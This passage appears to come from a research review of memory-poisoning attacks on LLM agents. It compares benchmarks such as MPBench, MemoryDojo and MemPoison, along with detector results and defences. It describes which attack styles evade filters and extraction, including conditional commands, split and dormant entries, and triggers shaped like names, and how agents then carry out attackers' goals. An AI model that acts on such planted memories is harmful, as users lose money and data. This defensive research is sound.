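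The zero success rate depends on the attacker's entries looking suspicious. When the attacker forged their origin to make them look like the agent's own, the success rate rose to 30% with 15 poisoned entries. The system also accepts genuine advice from other agents, which it recognises partly because it doesn't resemble an instruction, so it might also accept a false statement written in the same plain style. Wu and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack that revises its wording in response to the score.

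### Attackers respond to what defenders buy

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the attacker never reacts to the firm's security spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that following the older model generally leads to too little protection. With a rational attacker, the optimal spending can be as high as the entire potential loss. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), spending on defensive AI increases the attacker's return on investing in AI, because there is more defence to wear down.

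Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show that spending can still pay off when attackers respond. A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses (a rate *m*) and how fast to repair the system after a successful attack (a rate μ). The attacker observes both and decides how hard to search. If each side makes its best choice, the probability that the attacker gets in is:

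1 − √(*m*μ/θ), or zero once *m*μ reaches θ

The threshold θ rises with the attacker's gain and skill at searching, and falls with the cost of searching. If *m*μ is a quarter of θ, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting in. At 81% of θ the chance is 10%, and at θ the attacker gives up because the expected gain from searching no longer exceeds its cost. When *m*μ is below a quarter of θ, a faster *m* makes the attacker search harder, much as *The Adversarial Discount* would predict, but the attacker still succeeds less often.

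For a given repair speed, the defender should pay for full deterrence when finding weaknesses costs little, pay for partial protection when it costs a moderate amount, and accept the existing risk when it costs a lot.

On this account, memory poisoning is hard to deter because emails cost almost nothing to send, which makes θ large, and a poisoned note can sit in memory for weeks before anyone notices, which makes μ small. But slow repair also leaves room for improvement. Cutting the average repair time from three weeks to one day would deter attackers as much as finding weaknesses 21 times as fast. Faster repair helps most against attacks that keep benefiting the attacker while the note remains, such as copying every invoice. It helps less against a single fraudulent payment, because the attacker has the money before any repair begins.

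Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing and repair will eventually fix every attack on a finite list, provided that testers always have some chance of finding each one and that later updates don't undo repairs. If each of 1,000 attacks has at least a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left. But an agent's accumulating history might make new attacks possible as interactions get longer, so the list could keep growing. Each attack is still eventually repaired in that case, but some may remain open at any given time.

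### Losses that fall on other people

So far, the person choosing the risk has also borne it. But in the invoice attack, the leaked document contains a customer's data, and the customer had no say in how the supplier's agent handles its memory.

Suppose a breach in the earlier example would also cost outsiders $1 million. The company, counting only its own losses, still spends $123,600 and leaves a 22% chance of a breach. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend about $216,200 and leave a 16% chance. The company's choice is right for itself but leaves other people with more risk than the full costs justify.

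Firms can also expose outsiders to risk by using AI too widely. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses both how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on securing it. In an illustration based on breach costs in financial services, the firm would deploy 4 units if there were no security risk and 1.84 units given its own expected losses. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, a regulator would choose about 0.53 units if it could set both deployment and security spending, and 0.26 if it could only limit deployment. The units are arbitrary and Choi assumed the size of the outside losses, so only the direction of the result applies to real firms.

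Customers usually can't see how much a firm spends on security, so they can't avoid the careless ones. In the model in the Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, this leads firms to spend too little. The model's two remedies are a minimum level of security and a law that shifts the cost of attacks from customers to firms. For agents, such a law would make whoever sets the trust threshold pay *H*.

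### Harms that are hard to price

All these calculations need numbers that developers may not have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an organisation can't estimate the expected harm from its agents without a record of what they did and what each action was based on. Such provenance records are therefore useful even to someone who intends to accept the risk.

Choosing how much risk to accept is hardest when harms are rare and severe. If a true memory is worth $10 and a poisoned one might cost $10,000, the agent should trust memories only if fewer than about one in 1,000 are poisoned. To be 95% confident of that, a developer would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen memories and find none poisoned. If a poisoned memory might cost $10 million, the threshold is about one in a million and the sample has to be about 3 million. Even a sample with no poisoned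 memories covers only the past, and an attack could begin later.

An average loss also doesn't show how much a company could lose at once. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the first can bankrupt a company with $5 million in reserves. Choi notes that expected losses understate the cost to a risk-averse firm. An email that poisons one agent may also work on thousands of others that run the same software, so many losses could come at once. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to attacks that come in bursts, but a developer would still have to estimate how large the bursts are.

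A developer who can't estimate *H* can sometimes limit it. If the software refuses any payment above $500 without the user's confirmation, and allows only one payment based on each memory, a poisoned memory can't cost the user more than $500 through payments. If *B* is $10, the threshold is then about 2%, which the developer could test with a sample of 150 memories.

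## Are the most useful memory systems the easiest to poison?

Anyone choosing how much risk to accept is assuming that a safer memory is a less useful one. Researchers can check this on existing systems by measuring how much each memory helps the user and how often attacks on it succeed, but few have measured both. MPBench makes the most direct claim that usefulness and attack success rise together, but it compares two agents and measures only the attacks, not how useful each agent's memory is.

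### Two agents in MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent first does an ordinary task, such as handling an email or a file, using material that contains the attacker's text. A judge model then checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, which gives the write rate. If the instruction was stored, the user makes a related request in a second session, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction, which gives the influence rate.

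The cases cover six classes of attack, which between them use all four write channels:

- Explicit command. The outside content tells the agent to remember something.
- Conditional command. The content tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini was similar.
- Repetition. The content makes the same claim several times in different words, so that the claim looks important when the agent compacts its history.
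- Plausible false fact. The content contains no instruction, only a false statement that looks worth keeping under the agent's standing policy.
- False precedent. The content is an invented record of a task that went well, which the agent saves under the same policy.
- Poisoned procedure. The agent completes a task that includes a harmful step, then turns the whole task into a reusable procedure. Only HERMES writes procedures, so this class doesn't apply to OpenClaw.

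Multiplying the two rates for each class gives end-to-end success:

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | Influence | End-to-end | HERMES: write | Influence | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
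| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

By this measure, attacks on HERMES succeed about eight times as often. HERMES writes the poison to memory about twice as often, and once there, the poison influences it nearly four times as often, so most of the difference arises after the poison is stored.

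Dash and colleagues attribute the higher write rate to two design choices. HERMES has a much more permissive policy on what to save, which probably explains the difference for plausible false facts (65% versus 8%). It also compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text, a limit hostile content can easily reach.

Retrieval can explain only part of the difference in influence. HERMES copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so the poison is there whatever the user asks. OpenClaw, on their account, retrieves memories only when the model decides to search for them. But according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's documentation also describes a curated file of long-term facts that the software loads into every private session, and poison in that file would reach the model without a search. The same paper found OpenClaw's memory fairly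 unreliable from one session to the next, so the agent will often fail to use poisoned memories too.

Dash and colleagues conclude from these results that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more freely, to do better on long tasks, are "proportionally easier to poison". But they don't measure how well either agent does on long tasks, so the greater usefulness of HERMES is an inference from its design. MPBench does include 2,997 harmless cases, but these are used to count false alarms by attack detectors.

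The inference probably gets the direction right. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran both agents with six language models and found that HERMES fully completed more tasks with each. Its average lead was 2.4 percentage points in the first trial and 5.6 in the second, though it led by only one task in four of the twelve comparisons. HERMES also used 1.9 times as many tokens in the second trial, and the agents differ in many ways besides memory, so the lead may have other causes.

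Even with both measurements, comparing two agents can't establish a trade-off, because the more useful one would be easier to poison about half the time by chance. MPBench also used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agent had instructions to treat the block containing the attacker's text as untrusted. A real agent may not have such instructions.

OpenClaw's low rates don't seem to be fixed either. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES with three newer models, giving each agent either its own memory or one of three replacements. Across all configurations, the agents stored the poison 84% of the time, and the attack succeeded end to end 50% of the time. Half of the configurations used OpenClaw, so even if HERMES stored every poison, OpenClaw must have stored at least 68%, twice its rate in MPBench. The attacks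 differed from those in MPBench, and some reached the agent as direct instructions, which may explain part of the increase.

In MemSecBench, replacing an agent's own memory changed end-to-end success by at most 16 points. The share of poisoned cases in which the agent could remove the poison without losing genuine memories changed more, by up to 41 points.

### Five memory systems under the same attack

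MemoryDojo is a better test because it keeps the agent the same and changes the memory system. Yang and colleagues connected an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna to A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Like Mem0, Memora stores extracted facts, but it also links them to the conversations they came from.

The benchmark has 155 trajectories, which are sequences of tasks that the agent does in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo, which Costa and colleagues also used to test FIDES. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain, such as banking. Another 31 mix domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

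The attacker acts once, usually in the first session, by adding text to the result of one tool call. The text promotes a fixed goal, such as transferring $10 to a certain account. The benchmark then records whether the poison is in memory, whether each later session retrieves it, and whether the agent carries out the goal. Besides run-level reach, Yang and colleagues report the share of all later tasks affected, which is end-to-end success averaged over the later sessions.

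They then repeated the single-domain runs with an optimised attack. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, received a description of the memory system and rewrote the attack text over several rounds, using feedback from trials in a separate practice environment. This is an adaptive attack, although the practice tasks and tools differed from the benchmark's. The last column below shows the results when the optimised text arrived halfway through the trajectory.

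| System | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Later tasks affected | Run-level reach | Reach, optimised | Reach, optimised and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% | 52% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% | 47% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% | 11% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% | 12% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% | 39% |

Four systems stored nearly every poison, so they differed mainly in what happened after the write step. A-MEM's notes keep much of the original session text, and its search readily returns them. When Memora returns a harmless fact, it can also return a poisoned conversation linked to that fact. Graphiti stores the full session, but its search returns only relations between things. In one banking run, the store contained the attacker's text word for word, but none of the relations returned mentioned it. Only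 Mem0 often lost the poison at the write step, probably because it reduces each session to short facts.

Letta's results show how much the choice of measure matters. The attack affected 15% of later tasks and 17% of runs. If each later task had carried an independent 15% risk, the attack would have affected about 65% of runs of these lengths. Within a run, Letta seems to have followed the instruction either repeatedly or not at all.

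Optimisation raised reach for every system, by 5 points for Graphiti and 34 for Letta. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that led the agent to act rose from 24% to 64%. The optimised text also spread more. Of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved any poison, 63% retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or altered, up from 40% with the ordinary text.

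An attack inserted late has fewer sessions in which to succeed, which accounts for some of the fall in the last column. The share of later tasks affected rose slightly for Mem0, from 21% to 25%, but fell from 46% to 7% for Letta. In Letta, new content has to compete with existing memories, and its retrieval rate dropped from 72% to 30%.

The mixed trajectories tested whether a poison about one kind of work affects other kinds. The agent acted on the poison in other kinds of work in 27% of runs with Letta and in none with Graphiti. For the other four systems, the attack faded over time. With Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta loads its core memory into every session.

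How memory systems rank by exploitability depends on how long people have been using them. The order changed when Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack. Write rates for the poison hardly changed, but retrieval rates fell for every system, from 74% to 44% for Memora and from 56% to 8% for Letta. Letta's run-level reach fell from 38% to zero in 124 runs. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. Poison that arrived early stayed visible to the agent in core memory for dozens of sessions, but it mostly didn't get in when the store was already full.

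### The frontier in MemoryDojo's data

The runs with a long history are the only ones in MemoryDojo that measure recall. After the last task, the agent answers a question about the earlier conversations, taken from LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory. The runs also record the share of tasks completed, so they provide two measures of usefulness to set against run-level reach:

| System | Accurate recall | Tasks completed | Run-level reach |
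|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 76.9% | 79.2% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 82.7% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 77.8% | 21.8% |

If usefulness means recall, the Pareto frontier consists of Letta, Graphiti and A-MEM. Memora is not on it because A-MEM has slightly higher recall and the attack reaches A-MEM less often. Mem0 is not on it because Letta and Graphiti both have higher recall and the attack reaches them less often. Moving from Letta to Graphiti raises recall by 5 points and the attack's reach by 13 points, and moving from Graphiti to A-MEM raises recall by another 7 and reach by another 19. This looks like the trade-off between designs A, D and E in the invented example.

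A rank correlation summarises all five systems. It compares two orderings and runs from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* systems, and *d* as the difference between a system's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Among five memory systems, those that recall more tend to be easier to poison. Ranked from lowest (1) to highest (5), A-MEM, Memora, Graphiti, Letta and Mem0 are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on recall, and 4, 5, 2, 1 and 3 on reach. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

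When usefulness is instead measured by task completion, Graphiti ranks first but has lower reach than every system except Letta, so only those two remain on the frontier. The rank correlation falls to 0.1, which indicates almost no relationship.

With the optimised attack in a single domain, only Graphiti was on the frontier. It completed 81% of tasks with a reach of 30%, while the others completed 54% to 74% with a reach of 40% to 71%. Yang and colleagues repeated these runs with three more models. Graphiti was again best on both measures with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. With GPT-5.4-mini it had the lowest reach, at 2%, but Letta and Mem0 completed a few more tasks. For each of the four models, the systems that completed more tasks were generally harder to poison, with a rank correlation between task completion and reach of −0.5 to −1.

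All of this is weak evidence. With five systems, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six. The recall scores come from only 31 different questions, so one question is worth about three points, which is more than the gap between A-MEM and Memora or between Letta and Mem0.

A more serious problem is that the agent's memory was poisoned when it answered the questions and did the tasks. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning lowered recall for A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, but had no significant effect on Letta or Memora. The table therefore understates how useful some of these systems are when nobody is attacking, possibly by a lot. In *Utility Under Attack*, plainly worded false facts that made up 1.2% of the store reduced recall from 85% to 30%.

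An agent carrying out the attacker's goal may fail at the user's task, so higher reach would cause lower completion. This effect alone could produce the negative correlations. The optimised attack reduced completion for A-MEM (from 72% to 61%) and Letta (from 69% to 54%), but completion for Memora rose.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check, because it measured recall without poison and also used GPT-5.6-Luna. On LongMemEval, Mem0 scored 71% and Letta 55%, the reverse of their order in MemoryDojo. Swapping these two in the recall ranking would raise the correlation with reach from 0.6 to 0.8. However, *HEAMS* didn't test Graphiti, A-MEM or Memora, and it tested poisoning only on its own prototype.

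None of the memory systems tested was the most useful on every benchmark. HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system, did best on BEAM, which tests memory of very long conversations. On LoCoMo, a simple baseline that pastes the most recent history into the context window did best. It answered 94% of questions there, but only about 30% on BEAM, where the histories are longer. Whether the most useful system is the easiest to poison therefore has no single answer unless we specify what the memory is for.

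Task completion in MemoryDojo is a particularly weak measure of what memory adds. AgentDojo's tasks come from a single-session benchmark, so an agent can generally do them without remembering anything. When Goel and colleagues tested memory on a series of separate problems, no system improved accuracy by more than 1.3 points over having no memory. MemoryDojo's completion rates may mostly reflect how much each memory system interferes with the tasks.

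### Changing one setting at a time

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) changed one setting at a time in writing, maintenance and retrieval, measuring usefulness without an attack and then repeating the test with an attack. Unlike a comparison of whole systems, this design can show which feature makes a memory both useful and exploitable.

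For retrieval, they varied how many memories four existing systems returned for each question. Two of these, Hindsight and LangMem, are open-source systems that MemoryDojo doesn't cover. The questions came from LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Each cell shows accurate recall without poison, followed by end-to-end attack success:

| System | 1 memory | 3 memories | 5 memories | 7 memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
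| Mem0 | 29% / 5% | 42% / 25% | 53% / 33% | 59% / 36% |
| Hindsight | 29% / 9% | 47% / 36% | 56% / 48% | 64% / 54% |
| LangMem | 29% / 9% | 46% / 33% | 53% / 47% | 61% / 53% |
| A-MEM | 25% / 12% | 40% / 31% | 48% / 40% | 53% / 48% |

In every system, each step to the right raises both numbers. This is the best evidence that usefulness and exploitability are linked. They rise together because search ranks memories by relevance to the question, and a poisoned memory written for that question is about as relevant as a true one.

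Zang and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled version with 11 models, but that result is less informative because they gave the helpful and poisoned memories the same probability of retrieval and then raised it for both. The benefit and the harm were therefore almost certain to rise together.

The table also shows how much the design matters. At about 53% recall, attacks succeed 33% of the time against Mem0 and 47% or 48% of the time against LangMem and A-MEM. Switching from A-MEM with seven memories to Mem0 with five would prevent about a third of the successful attacks without reducing recall.

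Retrieving more memories doesn't always make an agent more useful. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, ran a similar experiment on a benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases. Without poison, accuracy was very low when the agent retrieved nothing, rose with one memory, and then stayed flat. Attack success kept rising as the agent retrieved more, most steeply for attacks that split the harmful content across several innocent-looking entries, because these work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces. The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiment because the questions were different. If one memory is enough to answer a question, a developer can limit retrieval without losing accuracy, but a question that draws on several conversations needs more.

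Other experiments have varied the number of memories but reported only how well the attacks worked. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an agent on GPT-4o-mini stored about 99% of the poison but almost never acted on it when it retrieved three memories. The attack succeeded much more often when the agent retrieved ten. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attack success rose from 34–39% with one memory to 67–73% with five, and changed little after that.

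However, *MemPoison* (2026), a different paper from the benchmark with the same short name, found that attack success falls once the agent retrieves more memories than the attacker has poisoned, because the extra ones are all genuine. This matches the finding on document retrieval that poisoned texts need to outnumber correct ones. Retrieving more memories helps the attacker while it makes poisoned ones more likely to appear, but once those have been retrieved, it helps the defender by adding genuine memories that can outnumber them.

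Usefulness and vulnerability to poisoning are less closely linked when an agent writes memories than when it retrieves them. Zang and colleagues divided each past interaction into small pieces, had the agent's own model rank them by likely future usefulness, and let the system save only the top share. When it saved half, recall was between 20% and 42% and attack success was generally below 10%. Saving everything raised recall further but also raised attack success to between 37% and 64%, so the lower-ranked half added much more risk than the top half.

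Better selection raised recall and made attacks succeed less often. In a test with one model, saving the half of the pieces that a language model ranked highest gave 43% to 47% recall and 2% to 8% attack success. Saving the first half to arrive gave 33% recall and 27% attack success. The existing systems fit this pattern. Mem0 kept 37% of the pieces and LangMem kept 75%, yet both had about 53% recall, and attacks succeeded less often against Mem0. However, the attacks came from earlier papers, so they weren't written to score well in the ranking. An attacker who knew about the ranking would try to make the harmful piece look like the most useful one.

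Maintenance came closest to separating usefulness from exploitability. All the results in the retrieval table are for systems with their built-in maintenance switched off. Switching it on, with five memories per question, had these effects:

| System | Recall, off | Recall, on | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 53% | 54% | 33% | 18% |
| Hindsight | 56% | 52% | 48% | 29% |
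| LangMem | 53% | 52% | 47% | 23% |
| A-MEM | 48% | 46% | 40% | 30% |

Mem0 had higher recall and a lower attack success rate with maintenance on and five memories retrieved (54% and 18%) than with maintenance off and three memories retrieved (42% and 25%). A developer who looked only at the number of memories retrieved would see a strict trade-off between recall and security and could miss this better option.

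Maintenance helps more against some attacks than others. In the controlled experiments, a rule that set aside everything from untrusted sources reduced attacks through tool results to nearly zero and hardly affected recall. The same rule did little against MINJA, which reaches memory through the user's side of the conversation, where the system has no reason to mark it as untrusted.

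## Can poisoned memories be recognised by their content?

Rules about untrusted sources miss attacks like MINJA, but a filter that examined the text of each memory, whatever its source, would not have this gap. If the filter were accurate, it would make the agent safer with little loss of usefulness, because the agent could keep learning from anyone and discard only the poisoned memories.

A filter's catch rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Each false alarm may remove a useful memory.

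### Four detectors on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench's attacks and harmless cases. PIGuard and CommandSans are small classifiers, while DataFilter and PromptArmor use language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All four scanned the incoming material, not the notes an agent would later write about it.

The table divides attacks into obvious ones (explicit commands, conditional commands and repeated claims) and plausible ones that resemble ordinary content (false facts, false precedents and poisoned procedures).

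| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 9% | 73% | 43% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 3% | 74% | 42% |

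DataFilter flagged harmless material more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best. If 10 of 1,000 incoming items were poisoned, it would stop about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. With so few false alarms, the filter is worth having even though it misses a third of the attacks.

However, the 68% depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers choose. Dash and colleagues didn't run the detectors together with the agents, but their figures allow a rough estimate for HERMES. Without a filter, obvious attacks succeed end to end 56% of the time on average, and plausible ones 30%. If PromptArmor removed its usual share of each, the rates would fall to about 9% and 17%, so attackers would do better with plausible attacks.

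Retraining raised PIGuard's catch rate for plausible attacks from 18% to 47% and cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to 9%, but adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse. The table therefore only partly supports the conclusion Dash and colleagues draw from the small gains after retraining, that the weakness is structural. A classifier can learn some features of plausible attacks, but these may be specific to the benchmark, because a language model wrote its attacks from fixed templates that a real attacker wouldn't use. Even with this possible advantage, no detector caught half of the plausible attacks.

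### Emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers on a harder distinction. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause was a claim that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, and in the other it was a neutral remark, for example that an automated reply would be fine.

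Two injection classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails. A classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the authority claim than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

Meta trained the classifiers to spot injections, so this doesn't show that the two versions are impossible to tell apart. A classifier trained on claims of authority would probably do much better, but it would also flag every email that truthfully reports an approval, because the email alone can't establish whether the user really authorised the action. The test also used incoming emails, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers would catch poisoned memories already in storage.

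Training the agent's own model to resist injections didn't solve the problem either. When the user asked only for a summary, LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to 54% of the emails with an authority claim. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained against prompt injection, replied to 88%.

### Poison that survives extraction

Two 2026 papers are titled *MemPoison*. Wang, Yang and colleagues present an attack on memory systems that store only selected facts, and Gao and colleagues present the benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases.

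Memory systems that store extracted facts already filter out some poison by accident. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison so that its poison entered through conversation. The attack succeeded end to end in 43% to 72% of cases when the store kept the text word for word, but in at most 2% with LangMem or Mem0, which use a model to extract facts. That model often dropped the trigger phrase as irrelevant, stored it separately from the harmful content or reworded it.

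Their own attack is designed to survive this step. It joins the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement, and it makes the trigger resemble a name because models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. With one poisoned entry among 2,000 genuine ones, the attack had a write rate of 91% to 100% across A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0. When the later request contained the trigger, the attack succeeded end to end 77% to 95% of the time.

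Wang and colleagues then tried two defences based on the text. One discarded entries with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest reduced attack success from 88% to 40%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%, because the filter discarded genuine memories with unusual wording. The other defence used a second model to reword every entry and request. It stopped AgentPoison completely, but the new attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

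A test on HERMES was more encouraging. The poison was a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's preference, and the agent's own model decided what to store. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time with four of the seven models, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because that model stored the poison in only 20% of attempts. When a separate memory system wrote the memories, an agent running on the same model followed the poison 88% of the time. A capable model can therefore refuse to store some poison because of its content. However, harmful medical advice is easier to catch than a planted preference about who gets copies of invoices, because a model can recognise the medical advice as harmful without knowing anything about the user.

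### Memories that become harmful later

Gao and colleagues tested filters that examine each entry as the agent writes it. Their benchmark has three kinds of poison. A direct entry is harmful by itself. A split attack spreads the harm over several entries. For example, one note might record that the company has a new archive, another that invoices belong in the archive, and a third the archive's address, which belongs to the attacker. A dormant entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month report.

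The table shows end-to-end success for each kind, averaged over ten models. Accuracy is the share of tasks answered correctly with unpoisoned memory.

| Defence | Accuracy | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Perplexity filter, standard version | 61% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| Consistency check on each new entry | 94% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judging each new entry | 94% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
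| Several defences combined | 94% | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. According to Gao and colleagues, the check prevents fewer split and dormant attacks because their entries contain nothing harmful yet when the agent writes them.

Still, on this benchmark, the best defences stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks of every kind and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The combined defence also considers how reliable sources are, so its results don't come from content alone. The attackers didn't revise their entries to get past any of these filters.

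A filter could look for split attacks by examining memories together, but a store of 1,000 memories has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. It is much easier to check only the few memories the agent retrieves. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source hardly affected direct attacks but reduced the success rate of split attacks from 52% to 17%, presumably because the agent no longer retrieved all the pieces.

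### True memories that mislead

A poisoned memory can be entirely true. An attacker could arrange for an agent to learn a lesson that is correct where the agent records it but doesn't transfer to other situations. Suppose an agent working on a test server finds that deleting a certain folder fixes a stuck program, and records this accurately. If the same folder on the company's main server holds customer orders, an agent that reuses the fix there would delete them.

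This memory would pass both a fact-check and a filter that looks for instructions or odd wording. The attack on the security system SED has the same form, since SED learned from a genuine episode and only the resulting policy was too broad.

To prevent this, the agent would have to store the conditions under which the fix worked and compare them with the new situation. Wu and colleagues' scoring system does something similar by penalising entries that are too specific to an earlier task. But even genuine memories come from situations that differ somehow from the present one, so a filter strict enough to reject every lesson that might not transfer would leave the agent with little to learn from.

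### Can a content filter come with a guarantee?

Sharma, whose SMSR relies on signatures and random sampling, argues that no filter based on content alone can give a worst-case guarantee. In the theorem, a filter is a function *f*. For a memory *m* and a request *q*, *f*(*m*, *q*) is 1 if the filter admits the memory and 0 if it doesn't. The filter is deterministic and uses only content. Sharma assumes that for any request, there is a fluent text whose embedding is as close to it as the attacker wants. The theorem then states that for every such filter, there is a harmful memory *m*\* that gets through:

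*f*(*m*\*, *q*\*) = 1

The proof constructs *m*\* by taking a long, fluent text on the right topic and adding a false claim, which barely changes the embedding.

The theorem is false as worded. A filter that admits nothing has *f*(*m*, *q*) = 0 for every memory, so no harmful memory gets through. The theorem would still be false if it required the filter to admit something, because a filter could admit only 100 sentences that the developer had checked in advance. That filter would be of some use and would still keep out all poison. The proof misses these cases because it shows only that an attacker can get past a similarity threshold, and a filter may use any other property of the text.

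The argument needs a stronger condition on usefulness to be sound. A memory is copyable if it is true and useful in one situation but the same text would serve an attacker in another. For example, a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account is copyable. A filter that reads only the content receives the same input in both situations, so it must make the same decision in both.

Let *a* be the share of useful memories that are copyable. A filter that rejects every copyable text keeps at most 1 − *a* of the useful memories. It follows that:

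- If a content filter keeps more than 1 − *a* of the useful memories, it admits at least one text that an attacker can use.

For example, if 30% of an assistant's useful memories are copyable, any filter that keeps more than 70% of the useful memories lets some poison through. A filter that keeps 80% must admit at least a third of the copyable ones, because the other kinds make up only 70% and the remaining 10% must come from the copyable 30%. An attacker who can keep trying needs to find only one copyable memory that the filter admits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies the same reasoning to the agent's action instead of the filter's decision.

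This version supports Sharma's main point but leaves the size of the problem open. The share *a* could be tiny for an assistant that remembers recipes and large for one that deals with suppliers, and nobody has measured it. Admitting a poisoned memory also doesn't guarantee harm, since the software may still block the resulting action. The result doesn't prove Sharma's inference that every defence needs provenance, either. SMSR's own sampling step, for example, ignores both content and source, and relies on a limit on the number of poisoned entries.

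Sharma's experiment is also weaker support for the theorem than it appears, because it tested only one simple filter and better ones might work. The filter combined banned keywords, a measure of randomness and a test for unusual meaning. Attacks succeeded 87% to 100% of the time with it and 93% to 100% without it, which Sharma takes as confirmation of the theorem.

Narrower guarantees are possible. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks entries for anomalies before the agent stores them, and proves a guarantee for poison within a certain radius. This is consistent with the sound theorem, which concerns an attacker who may write anything.

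### Comparing memories with one another

Consensus checks avoid judging a memory in isolation. The best-known example comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*. Their reply to the failure of ordinary filters is that a poisoned memory may look harmless by itself but leads to different reasoning from the genuine memories around it. The defence works as follows:

1. Retrieve several memories related to the request, four by default.
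2. Have the model reason from each memory separately, and reduce each result to a chain of entities and relations.
3. Measure how far each chain departs from the others, and set aside any memory whose chain departs too far.
4. Save the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and have the model revise its final plan if the plan resembles a saved lesson.

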